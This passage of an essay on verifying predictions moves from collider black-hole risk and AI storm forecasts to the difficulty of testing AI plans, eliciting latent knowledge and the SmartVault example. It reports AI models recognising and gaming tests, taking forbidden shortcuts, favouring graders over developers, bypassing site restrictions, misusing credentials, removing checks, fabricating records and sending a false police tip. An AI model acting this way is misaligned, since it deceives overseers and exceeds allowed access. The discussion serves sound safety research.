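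The Earth has survived all these collisions, but that alone doesn't show that the collider is safe. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. One made by a cosmic ray would start out moving at almost the speed of light. If it were electrically charged, it would slow down and stop inside the Earth, but if it were neutral, it would pass straight through in less than a twentieth of a second.

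Dense stars could stop even neutral black holes. Neutron stars are the densest, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that they could not settle the question alone, because their strong magnetic fields may take so much energy from cosmic rays that the collisions would be weaker than the collider's. White dwarfs are less dense, and some also have strong fields, but Giddings and Mangano found eight with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. If the dangerous kind of black hole existed, cosmic rays should have created some in these stars, and the black holes should have destroyed the stars long ago. Since astronomers can still see the stars, the paper finds "no basis for concerns" about the Earth.

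Other stars also provide better evidence than the Earth's own survival. As Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a perfect safety record even if most planets had been destroyed this way. A white dwarf many light years away could have been destroyed without killing the people observing it, so its survival is evidence of safety.

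This tests a prediction using naturally occurring events. But a physicist had to know what a black hole would do inside a star, and why its charge and speed matter, to see that old white dwarfs were the right place to look.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 10^−40. No record of safe trials could support an estimate that low. The estimate comes from an argument, which might contain a mistake.

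Ord and colleagues show how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A). In their example, the report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, there is one chance in a thousand of catastrophe:

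P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so replacing the report's figure with Mangano's 10^−40 would lower the total by only 0.1%.

One chance in a thousand of a flaw may even be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety study for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York. The study put the risk from one exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year, by an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be

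1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.3%

The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found that its safety case did not account for the survival problem described above. After they corrected for it, the estimated risk was still tiny.

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and in the example P(X) falls to about two in a billion. But if both rely on an assumption that has one chance in 10,000 of being false, P(X) is about one in ten million, however many more arguments rely on it. This is why it matters that Giddings and Mangano argued first that black holes would evaporate, and then that the danger would have been visible in white dwarfs even if black holes did not evaporate.

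The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows how to estimate P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, this probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. That seems too pessimistic for black holes. Even if the reasoning about white dwarfs were wrong, a disaster would still require gravity to be far stronger at short distances than anyone has observed, and Hawking radiation to fail while black holes could still lose their charge. A flaw in the safety argument would therefore be little evidence of danger. The formula still implies that once a calculated risk is very small, checking the argument is more useful than refining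 the number.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasters face a less extreme version of the problem. AI models have a good record on recent hurricanes, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a new one gives, on average, at least one more day of warning than leading older models. But nobody can test a forecast of an unprecedented storm until the storm arrives. Meteorologists call such events, which are physically possible but absent from the records, "gray swans."

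In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data. They trained new versions of the model, FourCastNet, on its usual weather data from 1979 to 2015 without those cyclones, then had each version forecast 20 real Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

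| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping the strong storms | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms everywhere | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms in one ocean basin | Some skill in that basin |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all the forecasts from the version trained without strong tropical storms at first predicted weakening, while the real storm was strengthening rapidly. The forecasts later showed the storm strengthening, but only to about Category 3. An official relying on them would have had no warning of a Category 5 hurricane and no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

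Ordinary tests would not have revealed this fault, because the same version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Running it more often would not have helped either. None of the 5,100 forecasts it made from each of two stages of the storms' development realistically reached the lowest pressures observed.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. A version whose training data included strong tropical storms only from other oceans could still predict some in the basin where they had been removed. Intense storms outside the tropics, which the researchers had left in all the training data, did not make up for missing tropical ones. Their central pressures were just as low, but they get their energy in a different way. So whether a storm is out of distribution depends on how it works as well as on how strong it is, and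 someone looking only at pressures would have misjudged which cases the training covered.

Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a known law. Above the lowest layer of air in a real cyclone, the inward push of pressure roughly balances the outward effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The AI forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. This check can be done without waiting for an unprecedented storm. But the version trained on all the data broke the balance too, so the check could not show which version would miss a Category 5 storm.

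Research published in 2026 has produced mixed results. The finding stated in the title of *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* fits the first experiment. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* supports the more hopeful result about ocean basins. It examines the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was unprecedented in the region but resembled storms from other regions in the AI models' training data.

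Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's location better than the European weather centre's physics-based system, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. These models had trained on data that included severe storms, so the results show progress on rare events but don't show that a model can predict an event stronger than any in its training data.

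Physics-based models have an advantage here because their equations are meant to hold beyond the range of recorded data. Such models can still fail, as Mercury's orbit and Castle Bravo showed. But meteorologists have a reason to expect the equations to work in a storm stronger than any on record, and they can examine that reason before the storm comes.

Even in physics, therefore, people can check only some predictions by trial. Forecasters can score a prediction of an ordinary hurricane's path within days, but they may wait decades for an unprecedented hurricane. An AI system's decisions can also have some consequences that people can check this way and some that they can't.

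When physicists couldn't test the outcome, they tested parts of the argument, which they could do because they knew what the parts stood for. If in 1946 they had had only an alien model's prediction that the air would not ignite, they could have tested the model's predictions about smaller explosions, and about fusion rates if it made any. But they would have had to work out that the prediction about the atmosphere depended on nitrogen, and Oak Ridge would have had no particular reason to make measurements on nitrogen.

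## Why the outcomes of an AI's decisions are harder to test

An AI that chooses plans also makes predictions, and people can test many of them the way Galle tested Le Verrier's. But people most want to know what a plan will do. Galle's test was easy because the result was quick, visible and harmless, and the prediction could not affect it. Each of these conditions can fail for an AI's plans.

### Slow results and ruinous ones

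Suppose an AI makes 10,000 purchasing and maintenance decisions a day for a large company, and the owners want to be confident that fewer than one in a million leads to a disaster. By the 3/n rule, they need about three million trials without a disaster. If they learn each result within a day, this takes 300 days. If the results take ten years, as they might when the AI picks a cheaper grade of pipe that slowly corrodes, the AI will have made over 36 million decisions before anyone learns the result of the first, and at a rate of one in a million, about 36 of those decisions would lead to disasters.

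The record would also describe a system that the company had long since replaced. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Rare disasters are hard to test for even when results come quickly. If a disaster occurs in one in a million trials on average, three million trials have a 95% chance of including at least one, so a test long enough to detect the fault will probably cause the disaster. A company can survive some disasters and learn from them, but Eliezer Yudkowsky is concerned with disasters that nobody survives. In the list of reasons for pessimism where he called AI "utterly alien", published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he puts most of the danger in the "first critical try". He argues that people can learn from failures of weaker systems but not from a failure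 that kills them.

Trials with weaker systems are still evidence, but they count towards the three million only if the system could have caused the disaster and didn't. A million harmless decisions by a program with no access to a power grid are little evidence of what it would do with access. Yudkowsky expects a large change from safe to dangerous conditions, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one never had to consider. Forecasters faced the same out-of-distribution problem with unprecedented storms, but they could wait for one to test their forecasts.

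### Failures that nobody sees

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the site's form as if it were a person who might have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

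Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had the tip in their records all along, but the site had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anyone counting the model's failures on 1 September would have counted this trial as a success.

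The harm was small, and anyone who read the form would have seen the problem at once. Other failures can look like successes even to someone who checks the result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. If the task was to get the data, a score based on the result would not have shown the fault, which was in how Claude got it.

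*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution because a model that can't reach real websites can't send false tips to the police, but it also prevents testers from finding out whether the model would send them if it had access.

People also can't observe what would have happened if they had decided differently. Suppose that an AI recommends replacing the gates of a dam five years early, the owners agree, and the dam holds. It might have held with the old gates too. When decisions are small and repeated, people can test the AI's advice well by following it at a randomly chosen half of the sites and comparing the results with the other half. They can't make that comparison for a single dam, a country's electricity market or the climate,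 because there is only one of each.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

The difficulties so far are matters of degree, and physicists have met most of them. Two others have no real counterpart in the study of planets. The first arises because a planning system compares many plans and proposes the one with the best predicted result, whereas nobody picked Neptune from a thousand planets because it was where Le Verrier said it would be. If the system predicts results as people will see them, this selection favours plans that look better than they are.

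Suppose ordinary plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and look exactly as good as they are. One plan in a thousand is misleading. It will look like a 12 to reviewers, but its true value is −50, perhaps because it hides a serious loss. The system draws some number of plans at random and picks the one that will look best to reviewers.

| Plans compared | Average apparent value of the choice | Chance that it is misleading | Average true value |
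|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 9.5% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 63% | −28 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | over 99.9% | −50 |

A little searching helps, since the best of ten plans is much better than a random one. With more searching, the selected plan's true value falls while its apparent value keeps rising, so the reviewers would see steady improvement. An auditor who inspected 300 random plans would have a 74% chance of finding no misleading ones. The auditor therefore has to inspect the plans that the system selects, and must be able to tell that they are misleading.

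In the example, the system need not intend to deceive anyone or make any wrong predictions. It predicted that the plan would look like a 12, and the plan did, so the system would get full marks on a prediction test.

The numbers depend on the assumption that misleading plans look better than the best honest ones. If the misleading plans looked only average, searching would filter them out. The assumption seems reasonable where reviewers reward good news, because a plan that hides its losses will look better than the same plan with its losses disclosed. It is less reasonable where a plan's appearance is hard to fake, as when the task is to produce a proof that a computer can check.

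Training can have the same effect as searching, because it reinforces whatever scored well over a very large number of attempts. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. But if the system's aims fit what its trainers wanted in every case they scored and differ elsewhere, no observation during training corrects them. He adds that people who score outputs make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to predict their scores very well will learn their mistakes too. On this argument, a better world model doesn't by itself make a system's plans better for people, and may make it better at finding the plans they misjudge.

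### Systems that recognise a test

The second difference from nature is that an AI may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that a system behaves well whenever it does so, and that it recognises a share r of n trials. Only the others reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate after a clean run becomes

3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n)

If r is 80%, three million clean trials support a bound of five in a million instead of one in a million, and if r is 100%, they support no bound.

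Models often write in their reasoning that they are being tested, and they are getting better at detecting tests. According to OpenAI, stronger models more easily spot inconsistent responses from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. Later models may therefore detect that a test environment is artificial even if earlier models did not.

It is less clear which way this biases the results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent heeds warnings it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

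The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They heeded the warning in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions. A model that takes the warning for a planted trick has reason to ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being evaluated, it made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

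A newer model may differ. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one rather obvious trap, so it is weak evidence about the model in general. Testers still fear this pattern most, because the model behaves best when told that it is being measured.

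The deeper worry is about what a model has learned to aim at. A model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, to reward it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, much as Newton's law and fixed ellipses give the same forecasts for a single planet. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

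1. Take two copies of a model.
2. Fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents (memos, news articles, papers) implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leadership prefers honesty.
3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents implying the reverse.
4. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
5. Subtract one rate of broken promises from the other.

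A model that follows its developers should break more promises in the second copy, and one that follows the grader should break more in the first. The researchers made the developers and the grader disagree because documents about the grader alone would have been ambiguous. A model trying to help users might also follow the grader if it inferred that users want whatever the grader rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The model therefore became much more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded, at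 least on this task. On choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to match the grader's preference more often.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But the o3 results come from models that the public never used, and from coding tasks, where training gives especially clear signs of what earns a reward.

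They also depend on an assumption about translation. The invented documents can change a model's beliefs about its grader only if the model has a concept of a grader that matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues think this likely, because any capable model has a strong reason to represent whatever assigns its reward. This applies the natural abstraction hypothesis to the model's own situation, where it seems plausible. But if the same method were used to test whether a model sides with an authority it has no clear concept of, a gap of zero would be weak evidence either way.

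Models probably recognise tests more often than they mention them. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its own risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The value of r in the formula above is therefore uncertain, and testers can't estimate it from behaviour alone if a model notices a test without showing it.

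### Is checking easier than producing?

Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI list that inspecting a plan can't replace waiting for its results when the plan comes from an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that outperforms people in that domain. The AGI considers options that people would not think of. Its plans rely on facts that people don't know; otherwise, people could have made the plans themselves. The plans also take effect in a world that people only partly understand, and the AGI can mislead people by choosing what to show them. He says an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that domain.

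Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as a general claim about checking. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that no person could have proved, and laboratories confirm protein structures that no person could have predicted. But in both cases there is a complete standard to check against. His claim concerns plans with large effects on the world, and nobody has a formal definition of a good effect or an instrument that measures one.

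John Wentworth similarly thinks that most of the goods in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had noticed them in the shop. A chair and a screen can hold someone's neck at a bad angle for hours, and when the neck starts to hurt, the cause isn't obvious. Buyers can't check for this, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. He expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety work to AI systems. There, he argues, a single property that is both necessary for survival and hard to check would be enough to cause a failure, however easy the others are to check.

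Paul Christiano thinks that checking is usually easier than producing. Most people can't make a chair but can tell whether one is comfortable. A reviewer also doesn't have to decide every hard case, and can send back code whose behaviour is unclear and ask for something clearer. Most importantly, reviewers can get help finding flaws. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone points to it. If one AI writes a program and another looks for flaws, people only have to judge the flaws that the second one reports. Christiano asked those who disagree for an example of a flaw that is still hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

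Wentworth answered that such examples would mostly go unnoticed, so their absence is weak evidence. One input that makes a program fail is enough to show that it has a flaw, but showing that it has none requires ruling out failure on every input. Repeatedly finding and fixing flaws improves a program without showing that none remain.

OpenAI now uses AI systems as auditors in roughly the way Christiano describes. The auditors vary a model's tasks and surroundings, watch what it does, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data. A person can easily confirm each of these from a log, which supports Christiano's view. These catches don't show how many failures the auditors missed.

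Christiano's argument has a further gap when outcomes are delayed. A security researcher can prove that a flaw exists by running the attack. If an AI critic predicts that a plan will damage a fishery in ten years, people can't run a test now that would prove it. They have to wait, trust the critic's world model, or follow its reasons in terms they understand. The prediction still helps them decide what to examine, but it is no easier to verify than the planner's claim that the fishery will be fine.

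Sending back unclear plans protects people only if they reject what they can't follow, and that may include most of what a superhuman planner could add. In medicine or engineering this loss might be acceptable, because clear plans that are somewhat worse would still be worth having. A company or country may find it hard to keep rejecting unclear plans if its rivals accept them.

Christiano also disputes that the first critical try must be the first chance to learn. In 2022 he said that researchers could almost certainly study how systems exploit flaws in their scoring in the laboratory beforehand, and measure whether a remedy works. He gave better than even odds that researchers could also study in advance systems that behave well only to pursue other aims later, if such systems turn out to be a problem.

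The promise-breaking experiment supports his view, since Højmark and colleagues produced a clear case of a model siding with its grader against its developers and measured how this grew during training, without harming anyone. Yudkowsky grants that such experiments help, but thinks they are enough only if people foresee all the dangerous problems, produce each of them early in the right form, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system. The first condition is the hardest to check, because a list of foreseen problems doesn't show what is missing from it. Physicists in 1946 were in a better position because they could put an upper limit on the fusion rate that held whatever details of the reaction they had overlooked, whereas nobody has a comparable limit for what an AI might do.

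### Substitutes for waiting

**Short-term indicators** are the usual substitute for results that take a long time to appear. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had had heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

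An indicator predicts a plan's outcome only as long as the plan works through the same causes as earlier plans did. People can check the indicator against old decisions whose long-term results are now known. This is worth doing when an AI makes familiar kinds of decisions, but it helps less with new kinds of plan. And once a system selects plans by an indicator, the indicator becomes the apparent value in the table above, so the selected plans are likely to be those for which it is least accurate.

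**Simulation** gives results at once, and disasters in it harm no one. To predict how a new model will behave after release, OpenAI takes past conversations with the identifying details removed, has the new model continue them, and counts the problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares such forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. In 13 categories, the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while tests using prompts written to be challenging did so in 7, little better than chance.

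This is good evidence that simulation beats hand-made tests for fairly common failures. For rare failures, simulation needs many cases, as any other trial does, and OpenAI says that some important failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use or may need conditions that its tests don't include. A model may also detect that it is in a simulation. When it uses software tools, a second language model has to generate the tools' outputs, and mistakes in those outputs reveal the simulation.

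Simulating a plan's effects on the world is harder than simulating a conversation. A simulator includes only the causes its builders knew about, so if a plan depends on something they didn't know, the simulation may show the plan failing when it would work, or working when it would do harm. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study the whole design without seeing why the air should come out cold. People could use the AI's own world model as the simulator, but then the simulation would share any error in the plan.

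**Splitting a plan into steps** lets people check each one separately. This works well when the steps don't affect one another, as when a proof checker goes through a proof line by line. In most plans, though, the steps interact. Orders for bleach and for an ammonia-based cleaner each look harmless, but mixing the two products releases a poisonous gas. A plan with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps and 161,700 groups of three, so reviewers can't check every combination and need some idea of which ones matter. An AI critic could point out a dangerous pair, and a reviewer could confirm the danger of bleach and ammonia in a minute. A combination whose effect takes ten years to appear would raise the same problem as the fishery.

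**Consistency checks** don't require an outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr observed that people can often say how two answers should be related without knowing either. No person can reliably correct a top chess program's evaluation of a position, but the program should give equivalent positions the same value. Two positions are equivalent, for example, if they are mirror images and the reflection makes no difference under the rules. The researchers found equivalent positions that a strong program evaluated in opposite ways. They also found that GPT-4 gave forecasts in which a sporting record got worse over time, which records can't do, and that an AI asked to decide on bail sometimes became more lenient when they added a crime to the defendant's record.

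In each case, people can tell immediately that at least one of the two answers is wrong, though not which one. For forecasts of disasters or of events decades away, this is better than waiting to see whether the forecast comes true.

Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues later turned the idea into a score for forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. For 60 cents each, a trader could sell the forecaster two tickets, one on each candidate, that pay a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. A larger guaranteed profit means the forecasts are less consistent. When the researchers compared language models on questions whose answers were already known, the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. They also published questions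 that will resolve by 2028, so that people can check whether consistency measured now predicts later accuracy.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy among today's forecasters may not hold for a system trained to be consistent, because a forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. If it gives every candidate in a two-way race a 50% chance, a trader who exploits inconsistencies can't profit from its forecasts, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict the winner. A system can therefore pass a consistency check with a coherent but false account of the world. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not how much it matters. The AI hurricane forecasts failed the check on wind and pressure whether or not the model could predict Category 5 storms.

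An AI's forecasts can also be consistent and correct but about the wrong thing. An AI might correctly forecast that every report on a plan will be favourable and that the reviewers will be satisfied. Those forecasts could agree with one another even if the AI's world model also contained a loss that the reports leave out. A consistency check could expose the loss only if someone asked about it and the AI's answer drew on that part of its model.

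## The argument that some facts must be read from inside the model

The guarded diamond comes from a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues on how to train an AI to answer questions from its own model of the world. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They argue that accurate predictions are not enough, and that the obvious ways of training an AI to answer questions might fail too.

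### A vault that passes every test

The diamond sits on a pedestal in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many doors, traps and other devices. Nobody knows how to combine the devices well, so an AI runs them. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given list of commands. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI picks commands whose predicted video looks good to them.

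Some lists are too long and intricate for anyone to follow. One of them might open a hatch under the pedestal and feed the camera a recording of the diamond. The AI correctly predicts that the camera will show the diamond, so it passes every prediction test even though the diamond is gone. As with the misleading plans in the last section, the AI need not intend to deceive anyone.

*ELK Thought Dump* (2022) accepts predictive accuracy as a way to choose between hypotheses but finds it inadequate as a theory of truth because it leaves no room for truth about the outside world.

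Christiano and colleagues say that the AI must "know" that the diamond is gone, or it could not have predicted the picture. A single scene doesn't show this, since a predictor that didn't represent the hatch at all would also predict a picture of a diamond. The argument is stronger over many scenes. If the commands open the hatch but leave the camera alone, the picture shows an empty pedestal, and a predictor that gets both cases right must distinguish them somewhere. This resembles one of their own criteria for knowledge, that some feature of the computation tracks the fact and that this tracking improves the predictions.

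### Two ways to answer a question

The natural next step is to add a reporter, a module that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Let q be a question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and let ω be the observations. In the notation from the start, Christiano distinguishes two ways to answer:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

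Answer turns probabilities over human states into a reply. A reporter that computes HumanAnswer is a human simulator: it computes what a person would believe after seeing ω and replies on that basis. A direct translator instead computes IntendedAnswer, which takes what the AI believes after seeing ω, uses c to translate it into human terms, and returns a reply.

To see how they can come apart, suppose that ω contains both a picture and the list of commands. A person receives both but can't interpret a long list, so it doesn't affect their beliefs about the diamond. Out of 1,000 nights, the person expects the following:

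- On 900, the diamond is safe and the camera works.
- On 90, a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal.
- On nine, a thief has taken it and left a photograph with a visible edge in front of the camera.
- On one, a thief has taken it and the camera shows a perfect fake.

While the reporter is being trained, a weak AI runs the vault. It never fakes a scene perfectly, so people can label every scene correctly.

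| Scene | Picture | HumanAnswer | IntendedAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe diamond (training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Plain theft (training) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Crude fake (training) | Diamond, with the edge of a photograph | No | No |
| Hatch and recording (later) | Diamond | Yes | No |

In the last scene, the person sees a normal picture and thinks the chance that the diamond is there is 900 in 901, or 99.9%, so HumanAnswer is "yes". The AI can interpret the commands, so P′ might put 98% of its probability on states where the diamond has dropped through the hatch. The map c labels those states "stolen", so IntendedAnswer is "no".

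Both reporters got perfect scores in training, so the scores can't be used to pick out the one that people want. This is the same problem as with the planetary orbits, except that the two accounts now differ on whether something valuable still exists.

Training might even favour the human simulator. People label the training data, so if they mistake a good fake for a real diamond, a reporter that copies the mistake scores better than an honest one. Christiano and colleagues think such errors are manageable. For example, trainers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and an AI critic could show people how their judgements might be wrong. If the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would also be tolerable. They therefore assume perfect labels for most of the report and ask whether training could still go wrong.

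Christiano argued that this could happen because HumanAnswer requires only P and O, while IntendedAnswer requires c, which may be much more complicated. A learner that favours simple solutions would then learn the human simulator. He described this argument as somewhat shaky, since c might be simple.

### Better evidence for the people who write the labels

The report is structured as a game between a "builder," who proposes a training method, and a "breaker," who describes a possible world in which the method produces a human simulator. One coherent counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to defeat a proposal.

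Extra sensors, such as a second camera, a scale under the pedestal or a guard who visits every hour, would each make the theft harder to hide. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools them all. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Even the guard's report could be false, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

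This proposal is the closest to ordinary science, where people who doubt one instrument build another. Its success depends on whether building a trustworthy sensor is easier than deceiving one, and that may vary from case to case. It is hard to fake a diamond's weight, hardness and sparkle all at once for someone holding it, but much easier to fake a large company's accounts.

The builder's next idea is to have a person, the operator, run the vault and try to fool an observer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and labels the scene "stolen". A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong, so it now scores worse on the labeled data.

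But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks for all 100 flaws. The reporter would match every label the operator gives and still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

### When learning is cheaper than explaining

If the trouble is that people know too little, AI assistants could run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results until people's understanding of the vault matches the predictor's model of it. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do this well, but object that the process could take too many resources.

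Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly makes small changes to all the network's numbers in whichever direction reduces its errors. The network keeps these changes whether or not anyone understands them, while people doing science keep a change to their beliefs only if it makes sense to somebody. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge.

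Suppose training the predictor costs $100 million, and training assistants that could explain everything it has learned would cost $1 billion. The report asks for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training, because otherwise people would have a strong incentive to build the AI without it. Another $10 million would pay for assistants that explain part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed person those assistants can help produce. It would match every label and still miss any theft that relied on something the assistants couldn't explain.

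The report compares this to a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, the protein predictor. A model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does might well cost much more to train. People might then find that the best way to study biology was to train large networks on biological data, though they would know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. They say someone could refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The evidence so far is mixed. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining them, but Lemos and colleagues easily recovered Newton's law of gravitation from their network because they had built it so that one part had to represent the force. The owner of the vault doesn't need a full explanation, only enough to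 learn whether the diamond is there.

### Borrowing the machine's model

People might skip the explanation and adopt the best predictive model directly. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches possible changes to people's beliefs for the one that would let them predict the videos best. People then use the improved model to run the vault and label what happens.

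The counterexample is that the best predictive model may not include the concept of a diamond. People who adopted it could predict every picture but would not know how to use it to label anything else, including the diamond.

People might still be able to interpret an AI's unfamiliar model. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world, along with the program that turns it into video. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts correspond to people and tables, because the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. They find this plausible but want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence, since a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) can't include "it will be obvious".

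They also mention, but set aside, the hope that people might need gradient descent only for narrow models, such as models of transistors, and could keep their own concepts for diamonds and robbers. This would avoid much of the problem if narrow models were good enough.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, perhaps their internal workings can. One idea is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, whereas a direct translator for one question needs only a definition of "diamond" in the predictor's terms.

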